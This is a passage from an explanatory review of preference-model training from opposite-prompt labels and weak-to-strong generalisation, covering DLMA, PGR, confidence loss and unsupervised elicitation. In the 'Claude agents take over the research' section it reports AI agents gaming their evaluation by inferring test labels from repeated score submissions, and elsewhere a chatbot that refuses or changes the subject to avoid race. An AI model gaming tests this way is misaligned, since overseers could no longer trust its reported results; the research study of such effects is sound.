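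Liu and colleagues justified the score by considering one word at a time. Suppose a user says "I hate my teacher" and the reply begins "That is". Continuing with "good" would encourage the hatred, so that word should be more probable after the unfavourable prompt, while "not" would lead to a safer reply and should be more probable after the favourable prompt. The reply's score is the sum of such differences over all its words. Liu and colleagues assumed that a word improves the reply exactly as much as the favourable prompt makes it more probable, and acknowledged that this may be rather a strong assumption.

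To check the score, they had people judge 1,000 pairs that the generator had written from opposite prompts. They also tested the score on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, an existing dataset with human preferences. In both cases, they compared the score with asking a language model which reply was better.

| Method of judging | Agreement with people on pairs from opposite prompts | Agreement with people on the existing dataset |
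|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, asked directly | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, likelihood ratio | 79.4% | 51.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, asked directly | 60.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, likelihood ratio | 80.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, asked directly | 66.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 87.4% | 85.2% |

On the generated pairs, the 7B model judged far better using the likelihood ratio than when asked directly, and better than a model ten times its size that was asked directly. On text from elsewhere, the advantage disappeared and the likelihood ratio was barely more accurate than chance. Liu and colleagues explained that replies from other sources differ in many ways besides harmlessness, and those differences also affect the probabilities. Replies the model wrote itself are more alike in other ways, so more of the difference comes from the prompts.

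The same thing happened with Anthropic's harmlessness data, which also supplied Yang and colleagues' test pairs. There, GPT-4's choices hardly depended on the likelihood ratio, so even a preference model that had learned the ratio perfectly might have scored close to 50% in that test. Their model's actual score of 52.4% shows that training on generated pairs prepared it poorly for judging other text, but not how well it ranked replies like those it was trained on, which is what claim (a) is about. The comparison is not exact, because the two groups used different versions of the generator.

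DLMA also makes it harder to establish claim (b), that the preference model is a better judge than the generator. On these pairs, a preference model could be 70% accurate and easily beat the 7B generator's direct answers, but still do worse than a calculation that anyone with access to the generator's probabilities can perform, which is 79.4% accurate. A preference model trained only on prompt labels learns to approximate that same calculation, so it would have to improve on the quantity it was trained to copy. Liu and colleagues did train a preference model on prompt labels, to compare the resulting chatbot with their own, but they did not report how accurately it judged responses or how often the prompt labels agreed with people.

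They did show that the score contains more information than the label. In pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF conversations, GPT-4 preferred the reply to the favourable prompt 35% of the time when R was between 0 and 10, and 80% of the time when R was above 30. A developer could therefore discard low-scoring pairs or give them less weight. Liu and colleagues set a larger target difference for higher-scoring pairs during training. In GPT-4's comparisons, the resulting chatbot beat one trained without the scores in 30% of cases, lost in 17% and tied in the rest.

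### Is judging easier than writing?

A model might plausibly recognise a racist reply more reliably than it avoids writing one, since people often notice faults in other people's writing that they would have committed themselves. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They compared how well a model writes answers, distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and explains what is wrong with them. Their measurements suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their criticisms. Similarly, the likelihood ratio in DLMA worked better than direct answers because the 7B model's probabilities contained information about harm that its answers did not.

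To compare the generator's writing with its judging, Yang and colleagues labelled the same generated pairs twice, once by the prompts that produced them and once by asking the generator which reply was better. They trained one chatbot on each set of labels and had GPT-4 compare the chatbots' replies.

| Quality compared | Generator | Chatbot trained on prompt labels preferred | Chatbot trained on the generator's judgements preferred |
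|---|---|---|---|
| harmlessness | 7B | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| harmlessness | 30B | 54.6% | 45.4% |
| helpfulness | 7B | 86.3% | 13.7% |
| helpfulness | 30B | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| quality of story outlines | 7B | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| quality of story outlines | 30B | 36.4% | 63.6% |

With the 7B generator, the prompt labels were far better for every purpose. With the 30B generator, they were still slightly better for harmlessness, but the generator's own judgements were better for story outlines. The larger model seems to have improved more at judging replies than at writing contrasting ones. Both models are small and old by present standards, so prompt labels may no longer have an advantage with a modern generator, especially one that reasons before it answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 agreed with people 87.4% of the time even when asked directly, which shows how much better a stronger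 judge could be.

A more recent comparison suggests that training can still help. *AIR* (2025) compared a trained preference model of 27 billion parameters with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was only asked to rate replies. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs with agreed answers, the smaller, trained model scored 94.3 and the 70B model scored 84.0. But the trained model had not learned from the 70B model's opposite prompts, so its success doesn't bear directly on claim (b). And when the researchers used each model to label data for training a chatbot, the 70B model's labels produced the better chatbot, by 1.4 points on average. They suggested that RewardBench may underrate language models as judges.

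### Did the chatbots improve on the generator?

Claim (c) is that the replies the preference model selects contain less racism than those the generator produces when asked to avoid it. No experiment here tested this directly by drawing several replies to the favourable prompt and keeping the best. But Yang and colleagues did compare their chatbot with one trained only to imitate the replies to the favourable prompt. Imitation can at best reproduce the generator's good behaviour, so a chatbot that does better must have gained something from the contrast with bad replies.

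GPT-4 judged 1,000 pairs of replies for harmlessness. With training data from the 7B generator, it preferred the chatbot trained with the preference model in 69.7% of pairs and the imitator in 30.3%. With data from the 30B generator, the split was 64.5% to 35.5%. Human judges rated how much better one reply was than the other in 200 pairs, on a scale where equal replies get 4.5 points each. With the 7B data, the chatbot trained with the preference model scored 4.51 and the imitator 4.49. With the 30B data, they scored 4.80 and 4.20.

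For the 7B data, GPT-4's judgments clearly favoured one chatbot, while the human ratings showed a tie. When Yang and colleagues reduced the human ratings to a choice of winner, people and GPT-4 agreed on 70.7% of these pairs. Part of the discrepancy may come from the human scale, on which a few large losses can cancel many narrow wins. The imitator's replies also averaged 26.5 tokens (words or parts of words), against 66.5 for the other chatbot, and GPT-4 may have given more credit for fuller answers. The human result is more relevant to claim (c), and it shows a modest advantage only with the larger generator.

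These chatbots also show that one can't infer a preference model's accuracy from the behaviour of the chatbot trained with it. Yang and colleagues scored the final replies with the separate model trained on human preferences, which gives higher scores to less harmful replies. The original LLaMA scored 0.26. The chatbot trained on the 7B generator's judgements scored 1.11, although its preference model agreed with people on only 35.6% of the test pairs. The chatbot trained on prompt labels scored 1.43 with the 7B generator and 1.28 with the 30B one, even though the 30B generator's labels were more accurate and led to a more accurate preference model.

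The likely explanation is that reinforcement learning needs only one kind of reply that scores well and happens to be harmless, rather than a good ranking of all possible replies. The chatbot trained on the 7B prompt labels often refused in much the same words. Only 42.5% of the two-word sequences in a sample of its replies were distinct, compared with 67.4% for the imitator. When Yang and colleagues removed helpfulness from the descriptions, leaving only harmlessness, GPT-4 still preferred their chatbot to the imitator by 69.1% to 30.9%, but many of its replies had nothing to do with the conversation. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever race comes up would produce very little racism, even if its preference model couldn't tell a racist reply from a thoughtful one.

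Liu and colleagues came closer to claim (c) by comparing their 7B chatbot with the generator under a favourable prompt. GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's reply in 47% of comparisons and the prompted generator's in 18%, with 35% tied. This result shows that a model can improve on the best behaviour of the generator that supplied its training data, at least in GPT-4's judgement. It doesn't show that a preference model has learned to rank more accurately, because DLMA has no separate preference model. DLMA trains the chatbot directly to raise the probability of the better reply in each pair relative to the worse one, using R to set how large the difference should be.

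DLMA's score also worked to some extent when both replies came from the same prompt. As R increased, GPT-4 became more likely to prefer the reply that the score favoured. This matters for claim (c), which is about ranking replies from the same prompt. Liu and colleagues plotted the trend but didn't give an overall accuracy, so we can't get a value from their plot for q, the share of mixed pairs ranked correctly.

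### How has the method developed?

Two searches of the preprint literature found no direct successor to Yang and colleagues' method for text in 2025 or 2026. Research on generating preference data has continued, mostly with other sources of labels. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes an increasingly popular approach in which a language model writes several replies to the same prompt, often five, and an existing preference model picks the best and worst as a training pair. It found that generating more replies and still pairing the best with the worst did not improve the resulting chatbot. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a large language model as the judge, after tests of different judges, prompts and scoring methods. Both approaches label replies by their content, so they avoid the errors specific to labelling by prompt, but they need a good judge to begin with.

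Researchers working on images still label pairs by how they were made, without a judge. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) takes a real photograph, has an image model redraw its most noticeable regions, and labels the original as better. The researchers discard pairs in which the damage is too slight to see. The equivalent for racism would be to remove pairs in which neither reply is clearly more racist, so that the preference model could not learn irrelevant differences from them. But deciding whether two replies differ in racism is much harder than noticing a badly redrawn face, and would probably require the judge that the method was meant to replace.

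### What did models learn from generated toxic text?

Accurate labels are of limited use if the generator's racist replies are all alike. Studies of toxic language have measured this problem more directly than studies of preference models have. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, trained models to rewrite toxic sentences in neutral language, which requires pairs of toxic and neutral sentences with the same meaning. They altered language models internally to stop them from refusing, then had them write toxic versions of neutral sentences. They compared the results of training on these sentences with the results of training on toxic sentences written by people.

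The model trained on human-written text scored 0.481 on a combined measure of neutrality, preserved meaning and fluency. Models trained on toxic versions of the same dataset's neutral sentences scored between 0.428 and 0.459. When the researchers started from negative film reviews instead, the scores fell to between 0.322 and 0.362.

Pletenev and colleagues blamed a lack of variety in the generated data. The human-written data contained 390 different insults, and the generated datasets contained between 293 and 386. One generator's most common expletive appeared more than 15,000 times, compared with about 6,000 times for the most common one in the human data. The model trained on human text also left the fewest different insults in its rewritten sentences.

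However, the number of insults cannot be the whole explanation. The dataset with 386 insults, almost as many as the human dataset, led to a score of only 0.338, whereas the one with 293 led to 0.451. The poor results with film reviews came largely from rewritten sentences whose meaning had changed, which would matter less to a preference model. Repetition is probably more relevant. If one word accounts for much of the racism in the training data, a preference model can predict the labels well by detecting that word, without learning much about racism expressed in other ways.

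Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, reported a more favourable result for generated text, which they obtained by having small generators, rather than a language model, write the toxic sentences. The generators learned from real toxic examples, and the language model supplied only neutral sentences for them to move away from. Li and colleagues replaced half of the training data with generated text and trained classifiers to recognise several kinds of hate on four datasets. They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed examples and false alarms.

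Averaged over the four datasets, a classifier built on the language model BERT scored 44.0 for hateful text when the missing half was left out, 46.7 when text from ToxiGAN replaced it, and 46.4 when the original half was restored. With toxic text that GPT-4o was prompted to write, it scored 43.9, no better than with nothing added. The order was similar for a second classifier, RoBERTa, except that the original half did slightly better than ToxiGAN's text and GPT-4o's text helped a little. Li and colleagues suspected that safety training made the language models' toxic sentences too mild, so that many read as neutral despite their labels.

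The averages include very different results for the two datasets that have a category for race. In one, which divides tweets into racism, sexism and neither, GPT-4o's text raised the BERT classifier's score for hateful tweets from 68.1 to 72.6, slightly more than ToxiGAN's did. In the other, which separates hatred based on race, religion and gender, GPT-4o's text lowered the score from 34.6 to 29.3. These scores combine all the hateful categories, so they don't measure how well either classifier recognised racism alone. The improvement on the tweets may not have come from realistic racist text, since translating the existing tweets into German and back raised the score to 73.4, while restoring the missing real ones raised it only to 69.7.

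## Does a stronger model surpass the weaker model that labelled its data?

Yang and colleagues trained a preference model with 7 billion parameters even when the generator had 30 billion. Hartvigsen and colleagues also trained classifiers far smaller than GPT-3, which wrote the training text. Other researchers have tried the reverse, training a large model on data labelled by a smaller one. If the larger model becomes more accurate than the smaller one, they call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

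Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. No such systems were available, so they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong model in place of the future system.

### How the experiment works

The experiment compares three models. The weak teacher is a small language model that researchers train on correct labels and then use to label new examples. The strong student is a larger language model that learns from the teacher's labels alone. The ceiling model is the same large model trained on correct labels, and it shows what the student could have achieved. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the other two:

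PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling's accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports a later experiment in which the teacher, GPT-2, was 64.7% accurate on a set of science questions. The student, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen-14B, reached 77.9% after training on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% after training on correct ones. The student therefore beat its teacher by 13.2 percentage points out of a possible 28.7, which gives a PGR of 0.46. The PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its teacher, and negative if it did worse.

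The same formula works for a preference model and prompt labels. In the earlier example, the labels were right on 90.3% of decided pairs and the preference model on 93.5%. If training on correct labels would have produced 98%, the PGR is about 0.42, but if it would have produced 94%, the PGR is about 0.86. A high PGR can therefore mean either that the student learned a lot or that there was little to gain.

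If PGR is above 0, then claim (a) is true, that the trained model ranks new pairs more accurately than the labels do. In this experiment, claim (b) is then also true, that the trained model is a better judge than the model behind the labels, because the labels are the teacher's judgements. With opposite prompts, one claim can be true without the other, because prompt labels are not the generator's judgements.

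### Good results on language tasks, poor ones on preferences

Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They tested the models on chess puzzles and on 22 language tasks, which they turned into questions with two possible answers. They also trained preference models on the human comparisons that OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT.

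Students beat their teachers in almost every case, but by very different margins. On the language tasks, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. Weak labels worked worst on preference modelling, the task that matters here. On ChatGPT preferences, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2, even when the teacher and the student were fairly close in size.

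If the people who supplied the preferences disagreed at random, the resulting noise in the test labels would not lower the PGR. When each test label is flipped with probability f, every difference in measured accuracy is multiplied by 1 − 2f. The PGR is a ratio of two such differences, so the factor cancels.

Burns and colleagues left the poor result as an open question, but they found two methods that helped. Before showing the student any labels, they trained it to continue the conversations in the preference data, using good and bad replies alike. This raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. They also stopped training when the student was most accurate on correctly labelled test pairs. Together, the two methods brought the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4. Developers could not use the second method in practice, because it requires the correct labels. But it showed that students with much weaker teachers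 often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the teacher's mistakes, well before they had seen every training pair once.

If this process continued until the student fitted unlimited labels perfectly, the student would copy the teacher and have a PGR of 0, because a weak teacher always gives the same pair the same label. A student in the OpenAI experiment could therefore surpass its teacher only by copying it imperfectly. A preference model trained on opposite prompts can also gain by averaging, because the same pair can appear with opposite labels. A model that fits these prompt labels perfectly learns the likelihood ratio, which for generator A ranked pairs more accurately than the labels did.

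### Letting the student disagree

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training penalty that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. They called it an auxiliary confidence loss. Let f be the probability that the student gives to "yes" on some question, and w the probability that the teacher gives. Let s be the student's answer turned into a firm choice, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The student then trains towards the target

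(1 − α)w + αs

where α sets how much weight its own choice receives. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 30%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so the student barely moves.

The weight α starts at 0 and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Once α reaches 0.5, the teacher's label can no longer move the target across 50% from the student's own choice. Early training therefore matters a great deal, because the labels can still easily change the student's answers. The method also adjusts the cut-off between "yes" and "no" so that half of each batch falls on each side, which prevents the student from giving the same answer to everything.

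The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the weakest teacher was paired with the largest student. The student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, and in a few cases it agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had learned from. However, the confidence loss slightly reduced accuracy for smaller students, and it helps only if the student's early choices are mostly right. A preference model trained on generator B's replies would probably begin by learning to detect mentions of race, and the confidence loss would then reinforce that habit.

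### Newer methods

These results are almost three years old, and later researchers have found the confidence loss less dependable. Lang and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and their own method on three sets of questions, using GPT-2 as the teacher and Qwen-14B as the student. The figures in brackets are PGRs.

| Model or training method | Science questions | Yes/no questions about a passage | Common-sense questions about a passage |
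|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| student, ordinary training | 77.9% (0.46) | 65.9% (0.04) | 72.0% (0.21) |
| student, confidence loss | 82.2% (0.61) | 62.2% (−0.11) | 73.4% (0.27) |
| student, selective training | 83.3% (0.65) | 68.6% (0.15) | 75.1% (0.35) |
| ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

On the yes/no questions, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its teacher. Selective training avoided this by using the teacher's labels for only some questions. Lang and colleagues first trained the student to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. When the predicted chance of a correct answer was high, they used the student's own answer as the label. Otherwise they used the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With a better teacher, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, selective training reached PGRs of 0.71,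 0.41 and 0.45.

The method needs some correct answers, because the student learns to predict when it is right by training on questions with known answers from other datasets. To use it for racism, developers would need human-checked pairs about a related harm, and would have to hope that the student's ability to predict when it is right about that harm transfers to racism.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied how developers should use unreliable comparisons. They had a small model write example answers to mathematics problems, database queries and instructions, some of them unsafe. A larger model trained to imitate these answers did better than the small model that wrote them. They then had another small model compare pairs of the larger model's answers, and trained the larger model further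 on those comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which, like DLMA, needs no separate preference model. This improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

Ye and colleagues also used the same comparisons to correct the example answers. In each round, the small model compared an original example with an alternative written by the larger model. If the small model preferred the alternative, they replaced the original with it, then trained the larger model again on the corrected collection. This worked better than DPO on all three kinds of task, and also when hurried human labellers supplied the examples and comparisons for an instruction-following task.

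Ye and colleagues think DPO failed because it exploited errors in the comparisons. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model prevented this, but it also blocked the large changes needed to undo mistakes learned from the examples. DPO did improve the model when the comparisons were always correct, so the unreliable labels were at least part of the problem.

Their result seems to conflict with that of Yang and colleagues, whose chatbot trained with a preference model beat one trained only to imitate. But the experiments differ in their tasks and training methods, and human judges in Yang's experiment saw a clear advantage only with the larger generator. For opposite prompts, the equivalent of label refinement would be to use a trained preference model to find pairs whose labels look wrong, correct or remove them, and train again. That could help with the occasional mislabelled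 pair, but not with a kind of reply that the first preference model had already learned to misjudge.

### Claude agents take over the research

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, reported a much higher PGR on preferences, using methods found by AI agents. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

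The report outlines five of the agents' methods, with PGRs between 0.62 and 0.93. All of them treat some labels as more trustworthy than others, but they judge this in different ways:

- The 0.93 method looks inside the student for a pattern of activity that separates better replies from worse ones, without using any labels. The teacher's labels determine which end of the pattern means "better", and training then favours pairs on which the pattern and the teacher agree. Finally, the method makes small random changes to the student and moves towards those that make its choices more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies.
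- The 0.78 method asks the untrained student for its own preferences, using several wordings and both orders. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of pair and combines the two opinions.
- The 0.75 method keeps the half of the pairs whose labels best fit the student's own sense of which examples are similar.
- The 0.68 method trains on the teacher's most confident labels first and adds the rest later.
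- The 0.62 method identifies pairs from which the student learns little during training, and moves their labels towards 50%.

The second method can reverse the teacher's label. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A to reply B and is right 70% of the time on pairs of this kind, while the student initially gives A a 20% chance of being better. The combined probability for A is 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 37%, so the corrected label favours B.

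Not all of this would apply to opposite prompts. Prompt labels have no measure of confidence, though the likelihood-ratio score that Liu and colleagues used could supply one. The check on reply order would be useless for an ordinary preference model, because swapping the replies only reverses the sign of the difference between their scores.

The 0.97 also needs some caution because the agents, though they had no access to the test labels, could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct answer from the change in score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, states that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup. Even so, repeated use of the same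 test tends to favour methods that suit that test.

New datasets provide a better check. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code. The score on code was about twice what the human researchers had achieved. The second-best method achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attributed this to the method's heavy reliance on the student's initial predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

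Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tested a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own helpfulness data, using the method that combines the teacher's and student's judgements. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspected that they had prompted the model badly, since they asked for only a single letter and did not let it reason first.

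So weak labels can teach a model more about preferences than they did in 2023, when PGR was low. But the evidence that PGR can be raised reliably comes from one pair of small models, and the study had no separate test for racism.

### Do weak labels point to something the student already knows?

Burns and colleagues hypothesised that students surpass their teachers because, as in the experiment with mislabelled photographs, the student may already have the concept. Even rather inaccurate labels are then enough to indicate which of its concepts to use. Researchers call this eliciting knowledge.

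Some of their results fit the hypothesis. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to do so. In another test, the researchers used correct labels to train a simple linear classifier on the student's internal features, and it was 72% accurate. When they first trained the student on weak labels and then fitted the same kind of classifier, it was 78% accurate. Training the whole student on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the weak labels had made the correct distinction easier to find in the student's features, even though those labels were often wrong.

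If the hypothesis is right, a model might need no labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, using a method that searches for labels that support one another. It begins with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds others one at a time. The method favours labels that the model can predict from the other labelled examples. It also enforces simple rules of logic, such as that two replies cannot each be better than the other. Labels can change during the search, so poor initial labels do limited harm.

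The researchers then trained Llama models on these labels and compared the results with training on labels from other sources.

| Task | The model's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| checking mathematical solutions | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) |

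The last row is closest to racism. Its test answers were the majority choices of four people, so the model trained on its own labels agreed with a group slightly more often than the model trained on individual people's choices.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used the method on 5,000 pairs of replies to train a preference model based on Claude Sonnet 4, which they then used to train an assistant. Another preference model scored this assistant about the same on average as one trained with professional human labels, but higher for chat and safety and lower for mathematics and code.

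One of their checks seems to count against the theory that random errors are harmless because they cancel out. The researchers took a set of correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's own labels. The model performed much better with its own labels. However, the researchers put the labelled examples in the model's prompt instead of training on them, and a prompt has room for relatively few, 160 for the preference task. Random mistakes may not cancel in so small a sample. The researchers' explanation was that the model's labels follow its understanding of the task, so the mistakes among them do not confuse it about what the task is.

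The method did no better than guessing when Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested it on an arbitrary preference. They created pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model could certainly have detected the word, but its existing concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun, and it had no labels to show that the sun mattered here.

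Unlike in the sun example, developers can name racism in the instructions, but that doesn't guarantee that the model will use the concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama models tasks in which two distinctions competed. In one task, each statement claimed that a comment from a news site was sexually explicit, and some of the comments were toxic. Most methods tended to detect toxicity whichever quality the prompt named. With political statements, they tended to detect whether the speaker leaned left or right, even when the task was to judge factual accuracy. Combining several methods, or adding correctly labelled examples of an easier task, only partly helped.

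A preference model could make the same mistake with racism. General rudeness and mentions of race are both probably easier to detect than racism. A model that learned to detect rudeness instead would catch a racist insult but give a high score to a courteous argument that one race is less intelligent than another. Prompt labels can correct this if the generator writes enough courteous racism under the racist prompt. If nearly all its racist replies are rude, rudeness predicts the labels almost as well as racism does, so training does little to teach the model the harder distinction.

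### Does a student become fairer than its teacher?

A student can become more accurate overall without losing its teacher's biases. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with Pythia models of 14 million and 410 million parameters. The models used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between the share of men and the share of women whom the model predicted to earn more than that.

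The study compared three ways of training. With ordinary training, the student was as unfair as its teacher. When the teacher's training included a penalty for treating the sexes differently, both models became fairer, but the student was still no fairer than the teacher. The student became fairer than the teacher only when its own training also included the penalty. The gain was up to 3 percentage points, which could remove 60% of the unfairness, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points.

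By contrast, students needed no special training to become better than their teachers at handling unusual or deliberately altered text. Greater capability was apparently enough for this, but fairness also required a penalty that specified what the model should avoid.

This is indirect evidence about racism, because the experiment concerned sex and income, and predicting equal shares of high earners is a different task from recognising a racist reply. Developers could not simply reuse the penalty either, because requiring the same average score for replies that mention race as for other replies would also raise the scores of racist replies, most of which mention race. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a stronger preference model will correct a weaker generator's prejudices by itself.

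### When the generator and the preference model are the same model

The weak-to-strong experiments depend on a student model that has more knowledge than its teacher. Developers who use opposite prompts often have no such student, because they may use the same language model to write the replies and then train it as the preference model. Yang and colleagues did this with LLaMA 7B. When they used LLaMA 30B to write the replies, the generator probably had more knowledge than the preference model.

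The preference model could still improve on the prompt labels, because a model may recognise a racist sentence that it wrote by accident. Training on many pairs could then draw out a distinction that individual labels capture imperfectly. The best support comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues, whose models labelled their own training data and improved without a stronger or weaker model.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. A language model's answers to separate questions may conflict, and several self-improvement methods can be understood as searching for the set of answers that is most probable under the model. The model's original training indicates which combinations are plausible. These methods add no new information about the world, but they make better use of what the model has already learned.

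This kind of gain is harder to interpret as evidence for claim (b), that the preference model judges better than the generator. In the experiment by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, the untrained Llama models were often no better than chance when asked for an immediate answer, so training made them much better judges. But the comparison doesn't show how well the same models could have done with time to reason. If careful questioning would bring out the same knowledge, the preference model is more convenient to use than the generator but not a better judge.

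Using the same model as generator and preference model may also make the preference model more likely to copy the generator's errors. Burns and colleagues suggested that large models copied few of their teachers' errors partly because another model's errors are hard to imitate. A preference model that began as a copy of the generator shares its associations. If the generator tends to associate a certain dialect with the racist prompt, the preference model probably has the same association already and can learn to rely on it from few examples. None of these experiments measured the size of this effect, though theoretical work such as *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) connects a student's errors to its teacher's.

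A developer could restore the difference in strength by having a small model write the replies and training a large one on them. A small model without safety training would also refuse fewer racist prompts, but it would probably follow the two prompts less faithfully, as the smaller generator did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The large model would have more knowledge to draw on, but the less reliable labels would make it harder to learn which part of that knowledge to use.

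## Which label errors does the trained model drop, and which does it keep?

The PGR measures how much accuracy a student gains over its teacher, but not which of the teacher's mistakes the student drops. That question has an exact answer for one simple kind of student, which scores each text by adding up a fixed list of features, each multiplied by a weight. Training changes only the weights, so the student can copy a mistake only if some choice of weights reproduces it.

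Suppose the student's features include whether a reply mentions race but not how many words it has. If the teacher gives too low a score to every reply that mentions race, the student can copy the mistake by lowering one weight. If the teacher instead gives too low a score to replies with an even number of words, the student cannot express this rule, and the mistake disappears in training. Both mistakes follow a rule, but this student can learn only the rule that its features can express.

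### Splitting the teacher's error in two

Let f be the correct scores, g the teacher's scores, and e = g − f the teacher's error. The squared size of an error, written ‖e‖², is the average of its square over all replies. With unlimited data, training finds the scores closest to g that the features can produce. The teacher's error then splits into a part that the features can express, e_kept, and a remainder, e_dropped, which is uncorrelated with every feature. The squared sizes of the two parts add up to the squared size of the whole:

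teacher's error = ‖e_kept‖² + ‖e_dropped‖²

student's error = ‖e_kept‖² + A

gain = ‖e_dropped‖² − A

Here A is the error the student would make even if it were trained on correct labels, because its features may not be able to express the correct scores either. The student improves on its teacher when the error it drops is larger than A.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proved the result for one teacher and a student that can express the correct scores exactly, so that A is zero. The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem, treating everything the student can express as a flat surface. The correct scores are a point on the surface and the teacher's scores are a point above it. Training moves the student to the point on the surface directly below the teacher, so the three points form a right-angled triangle. The squared distance from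 the teacher to the correct scores is then the squared distance from the teacher to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the correct scores.

The squared distance from teacher to student is called the misfit. In this case it equals the gain, so the further the student's scores are from its teacher's, the more it has improved on them. If the surface is convex but not flat, the gain is at least as large as the misfit. Convex means that the student can express any mixture of two functions it can express.

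Charikar and colleagues compared the gain with the misfit on simulated data, properties of molecules such as solubility, marks for English learners' essays, and French reviews of public services. The two were close in most tests. But when they swapped the models, making the one with better features the teacher, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The formula explains this, because a teacher without errors gives the student none to drop, so the gain is −A.

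A larger network can have worse features than a smaller one. When Charikar and colleagues pretrained their networks on much less data, an eight-layer network learned worse features than a two-layer one and became the weaker model. A large preference model would likewise have an advantage over a small generator only if its features described racism better.

### Equal teachers, unequal students

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) extends the formula to students that can't represent the correct scores, and to several teachers at once. In one of its examples, the teachers' errors have the same total size in two situations, but the students' errors differ in total size.

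| | Error the features cannot express | Error the features can express | Teacher's error | A | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first situation | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| second situation | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | −1 |

A developer who knew only that the teacher's error was 5 could not predict whether training would help.

An invented example shows how this could affect rankings. Suppose half of all replies are racist, and half of both the racist and non-racist replies are in a particular dialect. The correct score is 1 for a non-racist reply and 0 for a racist one. The student's features record whether a reply is racist and whether it is in the dialect, so A is zero.

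An erratic teacher scores a quarter of replies 2 points too high and another quarter 2 points too low, regardless of racism or dialect. A biased teacher treats the dialect as offensive and takes 2 points off every reply in it. Both teachers have a mean squared error of 2.

| Teacher | Teacher ranks decided pairs correctly | Student's squared error | Student ranks decided pairs correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
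| erratic | 68.8% | 0 | 100% |
| biased | 75% | 2 | 75% |

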